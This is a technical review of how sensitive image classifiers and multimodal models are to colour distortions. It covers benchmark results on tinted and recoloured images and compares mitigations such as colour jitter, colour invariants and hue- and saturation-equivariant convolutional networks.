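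Two studies, one by Hu and Shi and the other by De and Pedersen, tested the same six families of convolutional network, including MobileNet, a small network for phones. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over the 27 overlays of ImageNet-CV and the 15 versions of ImageNet-CD. The ResNet has 50 layers in the ImageNet-CV tests and probably 152 in the ImageNet-CD tests.

| Network | CV, clean | CV, average | CV, retained | CD, clean | CD, average | CD, retained |
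|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 75.9 | 69.4 | 91.5 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 80.6 |
| DenseNet | 82.1 | 70.8 | 86.2 | 77.1 | 59.5 | 77.2 |
| ResNet | 85.8 | 68.5 | 79.8 | 78.3 | 58.8 | 75.1 |
| VGG19 | 82.5 | 62.9 | 76.2 | 72.4 | 48.7 | 67.3 |
| MobileNet | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 71.9 | 47.9 | 66.6 |
| AlexNet | 71.6 | 31.9 | 44.6 | 56.7 | 24.5 | 43.3 |

Hu and Shi rank ResNet first, then DenseNet and VGG19, and GoogLeNet and MobileNet last, but this order does not hold for tinted photographs. GoogLeNet beats VGG19 under all 27 overlays except black and grey. ResNet50 is the sole leader under only eight overlays, all neutral or weakly tinted. GoogLeNet leads under seven of the twelve strong tints that have one channel at 0 and another at 255, and DenseNet leads under the other five. Under pure green, GoogLeNet scores 66.44% and ResNet50 51.72%.

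The six networks rank in the same order by retained accuracy on both test sets. This is reassuring, because ImageNet-CV probably consists of training photographs and ImageNet-CD does not. GoogLeNet's advantage is smaller on ImageNet-CD, where it leads on only four of the 15 versions.

### Did colour augmentation help GoogLeNet?

GoogLeNet's advantage may come from its training. According to a comment in an older version of the PyTorch code, the GoogLeNet weights came from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The current version, PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet*, attributes the same weights file to the original GoogLeNet paper and lists an accuracy of 69.778%, which matches the 69.8% on ImageNet-CD.

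Google's published training code for this family of networks, TensorFlow's *inception_preprocessing.py* (2016), shifts brightness by up to 32 levels and multiplies saturation by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 by default. A slower mode also changes contrast and rotates hues by up to 72° in either direction. There is no record of which mode, if either, was used to train the GoogLeNet weights.

The results on ImageNet-CD fit training with random hues better than the default mode. When every hue becomes red, GoogLeNet retains 94% of its accuracy, compared with 86% for ResNet and 85% for DenseNet. If random saturation had made the difference, GoogLeNet should do especially well on pictures without saturation, but it retains 84% of its accuracy on them, slightly less than ResNet and DenseNet (both 86%).

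Augmentation is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation. It also requires that the other networks saw less colour variation in training, and neither pair of researchers describes their training. GoogLeNet has no such advantage under simulated white-balance errors, which reduced the accuracy of all six networks in that test by about the same amount. Training GoogLeNet and ResNet50 from scratch, each with and without random hues, would separate the effect of the architecture from that of the augmentation.

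### Deeper ResNets keep more of their accuracy

In Hu and Shi's figures, deeper ResNets retain a larger share of their accuracy when colours are distorted. Hu and Shi nevertheless conclude that deeper ResNets are no more robust to colour, on the grounds that their accuracy declines in proportion. A proportional decline would leave the retained share the same at every depth. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the drop in percentage points.

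| Network | Clean | Average over 27 overlays | Average drop | Retained on average | Retained under yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 77.9 | 49.6 | 28.3 | 64 | 46 |
| ResNet34 | 83.2 | 53.4 | 29.8 | 64 | 51 |
| ResNet50 | 85.8 | 57.3 | 28.5 | 67 | 50 |
| ResNet101 | 88.5 | 63.5 | 25.0 | 72 | 60 |
| ResNet152 | 88.9 | 66.6 | 22.4 | 75 | 64 |

ResNet152 retains more of its accuracy than ResNet18 under all 27 overlays. Most of the improvement comes in networks deeper than 50 layers. Higher accuracy without distortion cannot fully explain the improvement, since ResNet101 and ResNet152 differ by only 0.4 points on undistorted photographs but by 3.1 points on tinted ones.

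These networks probably share a training recipe, which makes this comparison cleaner than most. The deeper ones also have more weights, though, so the benefit could come from overall size rather than depth itself. The exact percentages are uncertain because the ResNet50 figures conflict and training photographs were probably used, but the table does not support the claim that depth doesn't help.

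### EfficientNet size and training

EfficientNets come in eight sizes, from B0 to B7. Larger models have more layers, more filters per layer and larger input images. On ImageNet-CD, average accuracy over the 15 versions rises from 59.5% for B0 to 78.1% for B7, and retained accuracy rises from 77% to 92%.

De and Pedersen also tested two other ways of training the same eight networks. Adversarial propagation (AdvProp) adds adversarial examples to the training images and gives them their own batch normalisation statistics. In noisy-student training, a teacher network labels extra images, and a student network of equal or larger size learns from them while the training process adds noise. The table shows percentage accuracy on blue-only pictures, where the models differ most.

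| Size | Ordinary training | AdvProp | Noisy student |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 18.0 | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| B1 | 23.1 | 25.5 | 38.1 |
| B2 | 28.3 | 31.9 | 41.7 |
| B3 | 33.0 | 38.8 | 47.6 |
| B4 | 41.5 | 48.6 | 58.0 |
| B5 | 54.8 | 47.4 | 65.4 |
| B6 | 36.6 | 50.4 | 65.2 |
| B7 | 61.6 | 48.7 | 63.2 |

With ordinary training, accuracy rises steadily up to B5, falls by 18 points at B6 and then peaks at B7. AdvProp raises accuracy at six sizes and lowers it at B5 and B7. The 13-point loss at B7 is largely confined to blue-only pictures. Averaged over all 15 versions, B7 scores 77.7% with AdvProp and 78.1% without it.

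The dip at B6 and the apparent harm from AdvProp may have the same cause. With AdvProp, accuracy stays between 47% and 51% from B4 upwards, so the ordinary B5 and B7 look unusually strong. They may have been trained with different augmentation. Two sets of ordinary B7 weights are available. Hugging Face's *Model card for tf_efficientnet_b7.ra_in1k* describes a set trained with RandAugment, and its *Model card for tf_efficientnet_b7.aa_in1k* describes one trained with AutoAugment, which follows a policy found by an automated search instead of altering images at random. ninigg's *timm/tf_efficientnet_b6.aa_in1k on Ascend NPU* shows that B6 weights with the AutoAugment label also exist.

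If the ordinary B5 and B7 were trained with RandAugment and B6 with AutoAugment, the jumps would be due more to the training recipe than to model size. This is a guess, because De and Pedersen do not say which weights they used. Comparing the two B7 versions on blue-only images would be an easy check. Both have the same architecture, 66.3 million parameters and the same input size, so any difference between them would come from training.

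Noisy-student training helps much more consistently. It gives higher accuracy than ordinary training in 118 of 120 comparisons (eight sizes and 15 versions). The two exceptions are B0 and B3 with the Cb channel set to 0. The best model in the table is the noisy-student B6, which averages 81.0% and retains 94% of its clean accuracy.

The noisy-student recipe changes several things at once. According to Hugging Face's *Model card for tf_efficientnet_b6.ns_jft_in1k*, the student also learns from unlabelled pictures in JFT-300M, a very large image collection, and its training uses RandAugment and two methods that randomly switch off parts of the network. The gain could come from the extra pictures, the augmentation, the teacher's labels or a combination.

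### Normaliser-free networks, AugMix and ResNet-RS

NF-Nets do not use batch normalisation and instead limit the size of each training update. They therefore store no batch statistics that a tint could make outdated. On blue-only images, their accuracy rises from 43.7% for the smallest version, F0, to 60.8% for the largest tested, F5.

F0, a normaliser-free network, beats the six older networks but not the larger EfficientNets. De and Pedersen nevertheless conclude that normaliser-free networks are more robust to colour distortions, and that even F0 beats all its competitors. F0 has almost the same clean accuracy as EfficientNet-B4, which uses batch normalisation (83.2% and 83.0%). It scores about two points higher on blue-only pictures, and one to two points lower on magenta, red-only and green-only ones. Removing batch normalisation therefore brings no clear benefit in this comparison,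 in line with the small gain that Schneider and colleagues found on ImageNet-C.

A normaliser-free ResNet50 does better than an ordinary one on both test sets. So does a ResNet50 trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each picture and penalises the network if its predictions for the copies differ. ResNet-RS-50, a ResNet with an improved training recipe, also beats the ordinary network on both sets, and it beats the AugMix version on ImageNet-CD. Hu and Shi note that ResNet-RS-50 and the AugMix network do better on images with cyan and magenta distortions, where the ordinary ResNet50 does worst. Both papers show these results only as charts, so the exact gains are unknown.

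The AugMix result is interesting because its developers deliberately left out colour operations, although one of the operations they included, posterising, alters colours slightly by reducing the number of levels in each channel. The penalty for inconsistent predictions may also make a network more stable under changes that were absent from its training. Even with AugMix, accuracy on blue-only pictures remains poor.

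### Why these results do not isolate architecture

EfficientNet-B7 has higher clean accuracy than B0, more weights and larger input images (600 × 600 pixels, compared with 224 × 224 for B0). Larger images show more detail, which could help a network recognise an object when its colours are wrong. Comparing B0 with B7 cannot show which of these differences changes the accuracy lost to colour distortion. Comparing an EfficientNet with a ResNet adds differences in architecture and training.

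Models with similar clean accuracy can differ widely on colour-distorted pictures. Six models on ImageNet-CD score between 83.7% and 84.5% on the original pictures but between 36.6% and 54.8% on blue-only pictures. EfficientNetV2-L, a later design than B7, has slightly higher clean accuracy (85.4% against 84.8%) but scores 47.1% on blue-only pictures, almost 15 points lower than B7.

A fair test of architecture would train each network on the same pictures, at the same resolution and with the same augmentation, and repeat the training with several random seeds. The networks should also have similar accuracy on clean images, or the results should show the full relationship between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on distorted ones. Neither test set has results of this kind.

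### Vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2

Recent comparisons of vision transformers with convolutional networks match some of these conditions, but few of them test colour. One exception is the bachelor's thesis *True Colours* (de Rooij, 2026). De Rooij kept a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a ResNet-50 fixed and trained one new layer on top of each to identify the artist, style or genre of paintings. The tests used the original pictures, greyscale copies, hue rotations of 20° to 340° and random overlays with an opacity of 0.4 to 0.8.

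The transformer was more accurate in nine of the twelve combinations of task and picture version, but by small margins. The two new layers were trained identically, but the fixed networks beneath them came from different developers, so the advantage may not be due to architecture.

Colour mattered more for identifying a painting's artist than its genre. The transformer identified the artist of 42.2% of paintings after a hue rotation, 40.0% in greyscale and 27.6% under an overlay. For genre, such as portrait or landscape, the figures were 59.1%, 58.4% and 53.6%. These figures include paintings from the training set, so accuracy on new ones would probably be lower. Hue rotation did slightly less harm than greyscale on these paintings, the reverse of what Singh and colleagues found for photographs.

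Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, come closer to isolating architecture. They compared transformer and ResNet versions of CLIP, which learned from the same image-text pairs. They also tested DINOv2, Meta's transformer trained on 142 million unlabelled images. Each model turns a picture into a vector of length 1. If f(P(x, k)) is the vector for picture x after a change of strength k, their measure of instability is

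r = min_c max_k ‖f(P(x, k)) − c‖

The radius of the smallest ball that contains a model's vectors for all versions of a picture measures how much the changes affect those vectors. It is 0 if the changes have no effect and can be at most 1. The CLIP transformers had a smaller radius than ResNets of similar size for all nine kinds of change and on all three datasets.

Model size did not have a consistent effect on stability. Larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones, while the larger of two DINOv2 models was more stable. The benefit of size in ResNets and EfficientNets therefore may not apply to models trained in other ways.

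The nine changes include brightness and contrast, but no tint, hue rotation or missing channel. Changing brightness lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a large CLIP transformer from 68.4% to 66.3%, and changing contrast lowered it to 67.3%. The same changes lowered the accuracy of a DINOv2 model with a trained classification layer from 86.6% to 85.7% and 86.4%, respectively. Older networks also handle neutral changes like these fairly well and tints much less well, so the small losses are weak evidence of how CLIP or DINOv2 would handle a green overlay.

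Transformers and convolutional networks may use colour differently when something hides part of an object. *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026) covered parts of pictures with coloured shapes. People recognised objects less well when the shapes had colours from the scene than when the shapes were neutral, and most transformers showed the same pattern, though the effects were small. Classical convolutional networks showed the opposite. The rest of each picture kept its normal colours, so the result does not show which type of network is more accurate on images with a colour cast.

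There appear to be no published results on ImageNet-CV or ImageNet-CD for CLIP, DINOv2 or ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers. Broad audits often omit colour too. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 image-text models on misleading written labels, difficult natural photographs and generated pictures, but not on recoloured ones. SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, did best overall. Versions of CLIP with adversarial training were less accurate than ordinary CLIP on the difficult photographs. Kihara and colleagues also found that adversarial training made a ResNet-34 more sensitive to hue, so robustness to one kind of change is a poor predictor of robustness to another.

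### Multimodal language models

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 multimodal language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. The test used 493 pictures with questions whose answers do not depend on colour. Each picture had nine recoloured versions, made by rotating the hue of the whole picture, the relevant object or the largest unrelated area by 90°, 180° or 270°. A model scored a point only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine versions.

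The scores ranged from 38.7% for a very small open model, LLaVA-OV-0.5B, to 86.2% for InternVL2.5-78B. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 46.2% and Google's Gemini 2 Flash 70.7%. Larger models tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between total size and score. One exception was InternVL2-76B, which scored ten points lower than the 40B model in the same family.

This measure is strict. A model with a 92.6% chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the others, would get all ten right only 46% of the time. A model also loses the point if it gets the original wrong, so a low score can reflect a hard question rather than sensitivity to colour. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score on the same pictures to 69.9%, so some of its failures came from how it reached an answer rather than from an inability to ignore the colours. Measuring how much the recolouring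 itself reduced accuracy would require each model's accuracy on the originals.

Random variation is another problem, because these models can give different answers when asked the same question twice. In *Mutual Colormap Dependence*, Vohra, Jiang and Xu (2026) controlled for this in a test of four newer models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B. They displayed medical images in grey and in five colour schemes that scientists often use for measurements. In all six schemes, higher intensities look lighter. They instructed the models to ignore the colours.

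Their measure separates the effect of colour from ordinary variation. If p_k is the distribution of a model's answers under scheme k, p̄ is the average of these distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of how variable answers are, then

MCD = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k)

For example, a model that always answers "yes" under three schemes and "no" under the other three has an MCD of log 2, or 0.69. If a model answers at random under every scheme, its answers differ between schemes just as often, but its MCD is 0 because colour doesn't affect them.

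Vohra and colleagues questioned each model on 64 chest X-rays, three times per colour scheme. Colour affected all four models' answers. For Claude, at least one colour scheme changed the majority answer on 29 X-rays, whereas repeating the question in grey would have changed it on about four. For GPT-5.4, colour changed the majority answer on 16 X-rays, compared with about five for repetition in grey. Gemini's majority answer changed on 14, which is within the range expected from repetition alone, but a more sensitive test still detected a small effect of colour.

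The table gives accuracy on the X-rays in per cent. Declining to answer counts as an error.

| Model | Grey | Lowest of five colour schemes | Highest of five colour schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 64 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58 | 54 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56 | 49 | 58 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 54 | 32 | 41 |

Many of Claude's answers change, but its accuracy changes little on average because some answers go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Qwen loses the most accuracy, mainly because it declines to answer between 27% and 38% of the time in colour, compared with 8% in grey.

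These X-rays were difficult for the models even in grey, and a small alteration can easily change an uncertain answer. On a second set of 50 medical questions, where the models did better, the largest drops compared with grey were 4 points for Gemini, 6 for Claude, 10 for GPT-5.4 and 18 for Qwen. With only 50 questions about 16 images, a gap of a few points could be due to chance.

Adding a colour scheme to a grey X-ray also differs from tinting a colour photograph, and none of the four models is its developer's newest. The accuracy of the strongest current models on ImageNet-CD is therefore unknown. A useful test would give them the same pictures and list of 1,000 classes as the older networks, and repeat the question equally often for undistorted and recoloured pictures.

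## Making classifiers less sensitive to colour shifts

Developers can make a classifier less sensitive to colour by widening the range of colours in the training images, removing colour information, or building the network so that a change of hue has a known effect on its internal signals. They must apply these methods without knowing which distortion will occur, whereas white-balance correction and re-estimated normalisation statistics correct a particular colour cast after training.

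### Colour jitter

Colour jitter, the most common colour augmentation, randomly alters each training image every time the network uses it. It normally varies brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, each within a range the developer sets. *Maximizing Generalization* (2026), a study of Bengali character recognition, explains that a brightness setting of b multiplies all pixels by a random factor between max(0, 1 − b) and 1 + b. The study let brightness, contrast and saturation vary by 20% and hue by 10%. If the 10% is a share of the colour wheel, as in PyTorch, hues shift by up to 36° in either direction.

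At these limits, higher brightness can change the brown pixel (120, 80, 40) to (144, 96, 48), lower saturation can change it to (113, 81, 49), and a hue shift can change it to (112, 120, 40), an olive green. Changing the contrast moves each pixel towards or away from the picture's average grey.

Standard jitter changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, all of which leave a grey pixel grey. It therefore never produces a colour cast, whereas overlays, missing channels, random channel mixtures and white-balance errors all tint greys. Jitter can still help against casts. In Afifi and Brown's tests, HSV jitter helped slightly less than RGB jitter, which can tint greys.

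The range of the random colour changes also matters. *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked* (2026) found that basic jitter did not vary colours enough to cover a severe staining difference between sets of tissue images. By contrast, similar random changes clearly helped in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' work on stained tissue. One possible reason for the difference is that *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked* left all the competing methods at their default settings.

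In self-supervised learning, a network learns without labels by giving similar outputs for two altered copies of a picture. Strong colour jitter keeps the network from matching the copies by colour alone, in which case it could learn little about shape. Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) argue in *Planckian Jitter* that the usual jitter is too strong, because the network also loses information about the real colours of birds, flowers and food.

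Their alternative varies only the colour of the light. The program draws a temperature T between 3000 and 15,000 K and uses Planck's law to calculate how much light an ideal hot object emits at each wavelength λ:

S(λ) = 2πhc² / [λ⁵(e^(hc/λkT) − 1)]

Here h is Planck's constant, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant. The program converts this spectrum into one factor for each RGB channel, multiplies each channel of the picture by its factor, and adjusts brightness and contrast. This is the simple imitation of a white-balance error, limited to colours that real light sources often have.

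On bird and vegetable pictures under simulated light, the network trained with Planckian jitter kept a nearly constant accuracy from 4000 to 14,000 K. With default jitter, accuracy fell as the light moved away from white. The test favours Planckian jitter because the test lights come from the same family as the training lights. Zini and colleagues expect their network to learn less about shape and texture, so they also combined its output with that of a network trained with default jitter. This improved accuracy by more than 5% on several tasks.

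### Greyscale input and colour invariants

Converting every picture to greyscale, in training and in use, is the simplest way to remove colour. It makes a tint a much milder distortion, because a coloured overlay then has exactly the same effect as a grey one with the same luma. For example, the green overlay that lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 34 points becomes light grey. Greyscale protects less against hue rotations, which can change luma, and against missing channels, which can leave a picture very dark (a blue-only picture becomes almost black).

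Training on greyscale images reduces accuracy only slightly on many datasets. Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024), in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, trained ResNets on six datasets in colour and in greyscale. The greyscale networks were at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate, and on cars and pets they were slightly more accurate. On CIFAR-100 the two differed by 0.04 points, whereas the colour-trained network of Singh and colleagues lost 27 points when tested on greyscale CIFAR-100 images. Greyscale images contain nearly all the information needed, so most of that loss must come from the mismatch between training and test images.

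A less drastic option is to train the classifier with a teacher network that receives no colour information, since the student network still receives colour images. Kihara and colleagues found that a greyscale teacher did not reduce its student's accuracy on undistorted images, but an event-camera teacher did. Across five architectures, students of the event-camera teacher scored between 3.1 points (ConvNeXt-Base) and 13.1 points (VGG16) below ordinary networks on these images.

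Colour invariants are more selective than greyscale. They are quantities calculated from a picture that stay the same when the lighting changes. Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, start from a model of the light that reaches the camera from point x at wavelength λ:

E(λ, x) = e(λ, x)[(1 − ρ(x))² R(λ, x) + ρ(x)]

The light source is e, the material's own reflectance is R, and ρ describes the glossy reflection at the surface. Only R is a property of the object, so the aim is to cancel e and ρ.

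One invariant, W, ignores the strength of the light by dividing the difference between neighbouring points by the local intensity. If two neighbouring points have intensities of 40 and 50, the ratio is 10/40 = 0.25. With half as much light, the intensities are 20 and 25, and the ratio is still 5/20 = 0.25. W applies the same division to two colour-difference signals and combines all the edges into one map. C also ignores shadows and shading, and N ignores those and the colour of the light. H ignores the strength of the light, shading and glossy highlights, but not the light's colour.

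None of these divisions cancels an overlay, because the constant that an overlay adds to the intensity changes the ratio.

Lengyel and colleagues made the calculation the first layer of a ResNet-18 and let training set the scale at which it detects edges. They trained the network on daytime pictures of ten kinds of object and tested it on pictures taken at night. W raised night accuracy from the ordinary network's 48.3% to 59.7%, and day accuracy rose slightly, from 80.4% to 81.5%. The ordinary network had already been trained with random changes to brightness, contrast, hue and saturation, so the layer improved accuracy beyond what this jitter had achieved. N, which has more invariances, reached only 52.0% at night and 77.4% by day. Each extra invariance discards information that might identify the object, and here the loss outweighed the benefit.

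### Convolution that keeps track of hue

A layer is equivariant to a change if making that change to its input alters its output in a predictable way. Ordinary convolution is equivariant to position, so moving the object moves the pattern of responses by the same amount. In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) extended equivariance to hue.

Their first layer makes n copies of each learned filter, with the colour weights rotated around the line of greys by 0°, 360°/n, 2 × 360°/n and so on. This is the cube rotation used earlier for hue shifts. The layer applies every copy to the picture and stores the n responses along an extra dimension, so each feature map has n slots, one for each hue rotation.

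For example, if n is 3 and the filter covers a single pixel with weights of (1, −0.5, −0.5), it responds to red. The two copies have weights of (−0.5, 1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, 1) and respond to green and blue. For the brown pixel (120, 80, 40), the three responses are 60, 0 and −60. Rotating the pixel's hue by 120° gives (40, 120, 80), and the responses become −60, 60 and 0. The rotation has moved each response one place to the right, with the last returning to the front.

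This holds in general. If x is a pixel, ψ the filter's colour weights and H(k) the rotation by k steps, the response in slot k is y_k = x · H(k)ψ. Rotating two vectors by the same angle does not change their product, so for an input rotated by m steps

H(m)x · H(k)ψ = x · H(k − m)ψ = y_(k − m)

with the slots counted in a circle. Later layers have a weight for each slot and use copies in which these weights move round by one slot at a time. They therefore pass the rearrangement on instead of scrambling it.

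If the final answer should not depend on hue, the network keeps only the largest response across the slots, which in the example is 60 before and after the rotation. Lengyel and colleagues used this pooling step in their tests on photographs, and without it the network was as sensitive to hue as an ordinary one. A network with this step cannot distinguish a picture from a copy with every hue turned by exactly 120°, but it can still use smaller colour differences and the contrasts between parts of a picture.

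The layer also needs all three channels to be normalised with the same mean and standard deviation. If each channel had its own, as is usual, a hue shift would no longer be a rotation around the line of greys.

Clipping makes the symmetry approximate for rotations other than 120° and 240°. With n = 4, the steps are 90°. Rotating pure red, (255, 0, 0), by 90° gives (85, 232, −62), and software clips the −62 to 0. The copy of the red filter rotated by 90° has weights of about (0, 0.87, −0.87). Its response to the unclipped colour would be 255, the same as the original filter's response to red, but its response to the clipped colour is 201. Lengyel and colleagues found that accuracy differed between angles at which it should have been equal, and that the difference disappeared when they left the test values unclipped.

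### What equivariance adds to jitter

The clearest success is on long-tailed ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. Its 30 classes combine ten digits with three colours, and some classes have far fewer of the 1,514 training images than others. Averaged over ten runs, the equivariant network scored 91.35%, compared with 71.59% for an ordinary network with about as many weights. The gain was largest for rare classes. An equivariant network trained on many red fours and few blue ones can use the shape it learned from the red fours to recognise the blue ones. The task suits the method unusually well, because the digits are red, green and blue, which are exactly 120° apart in hue, like the filter copies.

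Lengyel and colleagues compared all three approaches on photographs, using ResNets with about the same number of weights. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the original pictures and averaged over hue shifts from −180° to 180°. Some networks use the new layers only in their first two stages (groups of layers).

| Network and training | Flowers-102 | Flowers-102, hue shifts | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, hue shifts | ImageNet | ImageNet, hue shifts |
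|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 13.4 | 71.3 | 47.0 | 69.7 | 54.7 |
| Invariant W as first layer | 68.7 | 59.0 | 38.8 | 37.1 | 65.8 | 64.6 |
| Equivariant, all stages | 68.2 | 33.3 | 71.4 | 59.0 | 66.9 | 56.9 |
| Equivariant, two stages | 68.4 | 33.3 | 72.2 | 62.1 | 70.0 | 62.3 |
| Ordinary with jitter | 68.8 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 67.1 |
| Equivariant, all stages, with jitter | 74.2 | 73.9 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 65.6 | 64.5 |
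| Equivariant, two stages, with jitter | 71.7 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 71.3 | 69.4 | 68.7 |

On Flowers-102, the ordinary network's accuracy falls steeply as soon as the hue changes. The equivariant network's accuracy peaks at hue shifts of −120°, 0° and 120°, and adding copies produces more peaks. Its average is only 33.3% because accuracy is much lower between the three peaks.

Hue jitter during training raises the equivariant network's accuracy at hue shifts between its three peaks. With a jitter setting of 0.2 or more, accuracy barely changes with hue shift. If the setting is a fraction of the colour wheel, 0.2 means shifts of up to 72°, which is enough to cover the gaps because no hue is more than 60° from a peak. An ordinary network has only one peak, so jitter has to cover the whole wheel.

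Jitter alone protects against hue shifts better than equivariance alone on all eight datasets compared, though the test uses the same hue shifts as the jitter. Adding equivariance to jitter raises average accuracy by another 5.4 points on hue-shifted flowers and 1.6 points on ImageNet, but does not help on cars. Jitter did not make the networks worse at recognising flowers in their original colours. The harm that Zini and colleagues describe may be greater in self-supervised training, where the network has no labels from which to learn that colour is useful.

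The invariant W is stable under hue shifts on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 it loses almost half of its accuracy even without a shift. This is probably because an edge map of a picture only 32 pixels wide leaves out too much detail. Missing colour cannot explain the loss, since training on greyscale images did not reduce accuracy on that dataset.

Equivariant networks also need more computation. An ordinary ResNet-18 performs 3.59 billion multiplications and additions per picture, compared with 7.37 billion for the two-stage version and 10.32 billion for the fully equivariant one. Lengyel and colleagues also had to give the equivariant networks fewer filters to keep the number of weights constant. Having fewer filters probably explains why the fully equivariant network is less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

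### Extending the symmetry to saturation

Yang and colleagues rotate the hue of the picture instead of rotating the filters. They work in HSL, which is similar to HSV but measures lightness differently. Adding to the hue in HSL never produces an invalid value, so their method avoids the clipping problem for any number of steps.

They also added saturation. The first layer makes copies of the picture with lower, unchanged and higher saturation, and a saturation shift in the input moves the responses along the row of slots. Because saturation has a minimum and a maximum, responses at one end of the row are lost and zeros fill the gap at the other, so the symmetry is again only approximate.

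Saturation equivariance improved accuracy on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals. On images from a hospital absent from training, the saturation-equivariant network scored 83.9%, compared with 71.1% for an ordinary ResNet50 and 71.2% for the hue-equivariant network of Lengyel and colleagues. The hospitals' images differ visibly in saturation, which would explain why hue equivariance did not help.

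*A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* removes the problem at the ends of the saturation scale by placing saturation on a circle, where each value between the extremes appears twice. Shifts then wrap round as they do for hue. The measured deviation from exact equivariance fell from an average of 0.445 to about 0.000005, and accuracy on Camelyon17 rose to 87.9%. But equivariance is exact only for shifts that turn every pixel by the same angle on the circle. Going from a saturation of 50% to 75% takes a turn of 30°, while going from 75% to 100% takes 60°, so adding the same amount of saturation to every pixel can turn different pixels by different angles.

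Building in more symmetries did not help on this dataset. A network with four steps each for hue and saturation scored 79.1%, and one that also included luminance scored 80.0%. With the number of weights held constant, each added symmetry reduces the number of filters. The version with all three also needed about 32 times as much memory in training as one with none, and trained at about a twelfth of the speed. Neither paper compares its networks with colour augmentation on Camelyon17, so it is unclear whether jitter would have achieved the same results with less memory and training time.

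### Does robustness carry over to other distortions?

Robustness to one colour distortion only sometimes carries over to others. *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* also tested augmentation on images whose saturation was lowered by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Caltech-101 | Oxford-IIIT Pets | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
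| Ordinary | 43.7 | 42.1 | 69.7 | 52.4 |
| Colour jitter | 51.0 | 48.1 | 71.1 | 56.9 |
| AugMix | 64.5 | 55.2 | 76.4 | 53.1 |
| Planckian jitter | 62.0 | 58.6 | 76.3 | 52.9 |

AugMix and Planckian jitter do better than ordinary jitter on three of the four datasets, although AugMix leaves out colour operations and Planckian jitter varies only the light. In the comparison by Lengyel and colleagues, however, AugMix gave little protection against hue shifts. It raised average accuracy under these shifts from 51.1% to 51.8% on Caltech-101 and from 13.4% to 16.0% on Flowers-102, even though it improved accuracy on the original flower images by almost nine points. A network that copes with faded colours can evidently still depend on correct hues.

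Building colour symmetries into a network protects against an even narrower range of shifts. On Caltech-101, the saturation-equivariant network from *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* scored 57.8% on faded pictures, 14 points more than the ordinary network, but 29.6% on darkened pictures, only 3.5 points more. The luminance-equivariant version gained 23.5 points on darkened pictures and 2.3 on faded ones. The paper concludes that its networks consistently outperform augmentation, but AugMix beats all of them on the faded Caltech-101 pictures.

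Jitter improved accuracy on darkened pictures in five of six datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it cut accuracy from 63.2% to 36.4%. The paper does not explain why. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, training on swapped channels helped much less with greyscale. Together, these results are a good reason to test each kind of distortion separately.

### Ignoring colour or using it

Networks that ignore colour are less accurate when classes differ by colour. In the 30-class digit task, each digit appears in three colours that count as separate classes, so a network that identifies every digit correctly but ignores colour can score at most 33%. The greyscale network of Lengyel and colleagues scored 24.2%, and the equivariant network with pooling across hues scored 29.4%. Adding colour jitter lowered the accuracy of the equivariant network without pooling to that of the pooled one.

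In a second digit test, Lengyel and colleagues gave each of ten digits its own typical hue and varied how far individual examples differed from it. The equivariant network did better than the ordinary one at every setting. Once the standard deviation of the hues reached 48°, the pooled network did better than the unpooled one, because colour was by then such a poor guide to the digit that it helped to ignore it.

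In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found the same trade-off in models that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. In simulation, a coloured spotlight reduced the success rate of one such model, SmolVLA, from 89.4% to 0% on a set of object-handling tasks. After training with hue shifts of up to 180° and wide changes in saturation and brightness, the model succeeded 93.2% of the time under the spotlight.

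A greyscale test showed that the jitter-trained model had learned to make little use of colour. It did as well on grey pictures (90.5%) as on coloured ones (89.8%), while the original model fell to 10.0% on grey pictures. This problem did not show in the ordinary success rate because the simulated tasks rarely required the robot to tell objects apart by colour alone.

Watanabe and colleagues also tested the models on a real robot arm, which had to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. Under normal light, the original model succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials and the jitter-trained model in 48.8%. The jitter-trained model picked the wrong-coloured ball in 37 trials and succeeded in 39, as would be expected if it chose between the balls at random. Its other four trials failed for other reasons.

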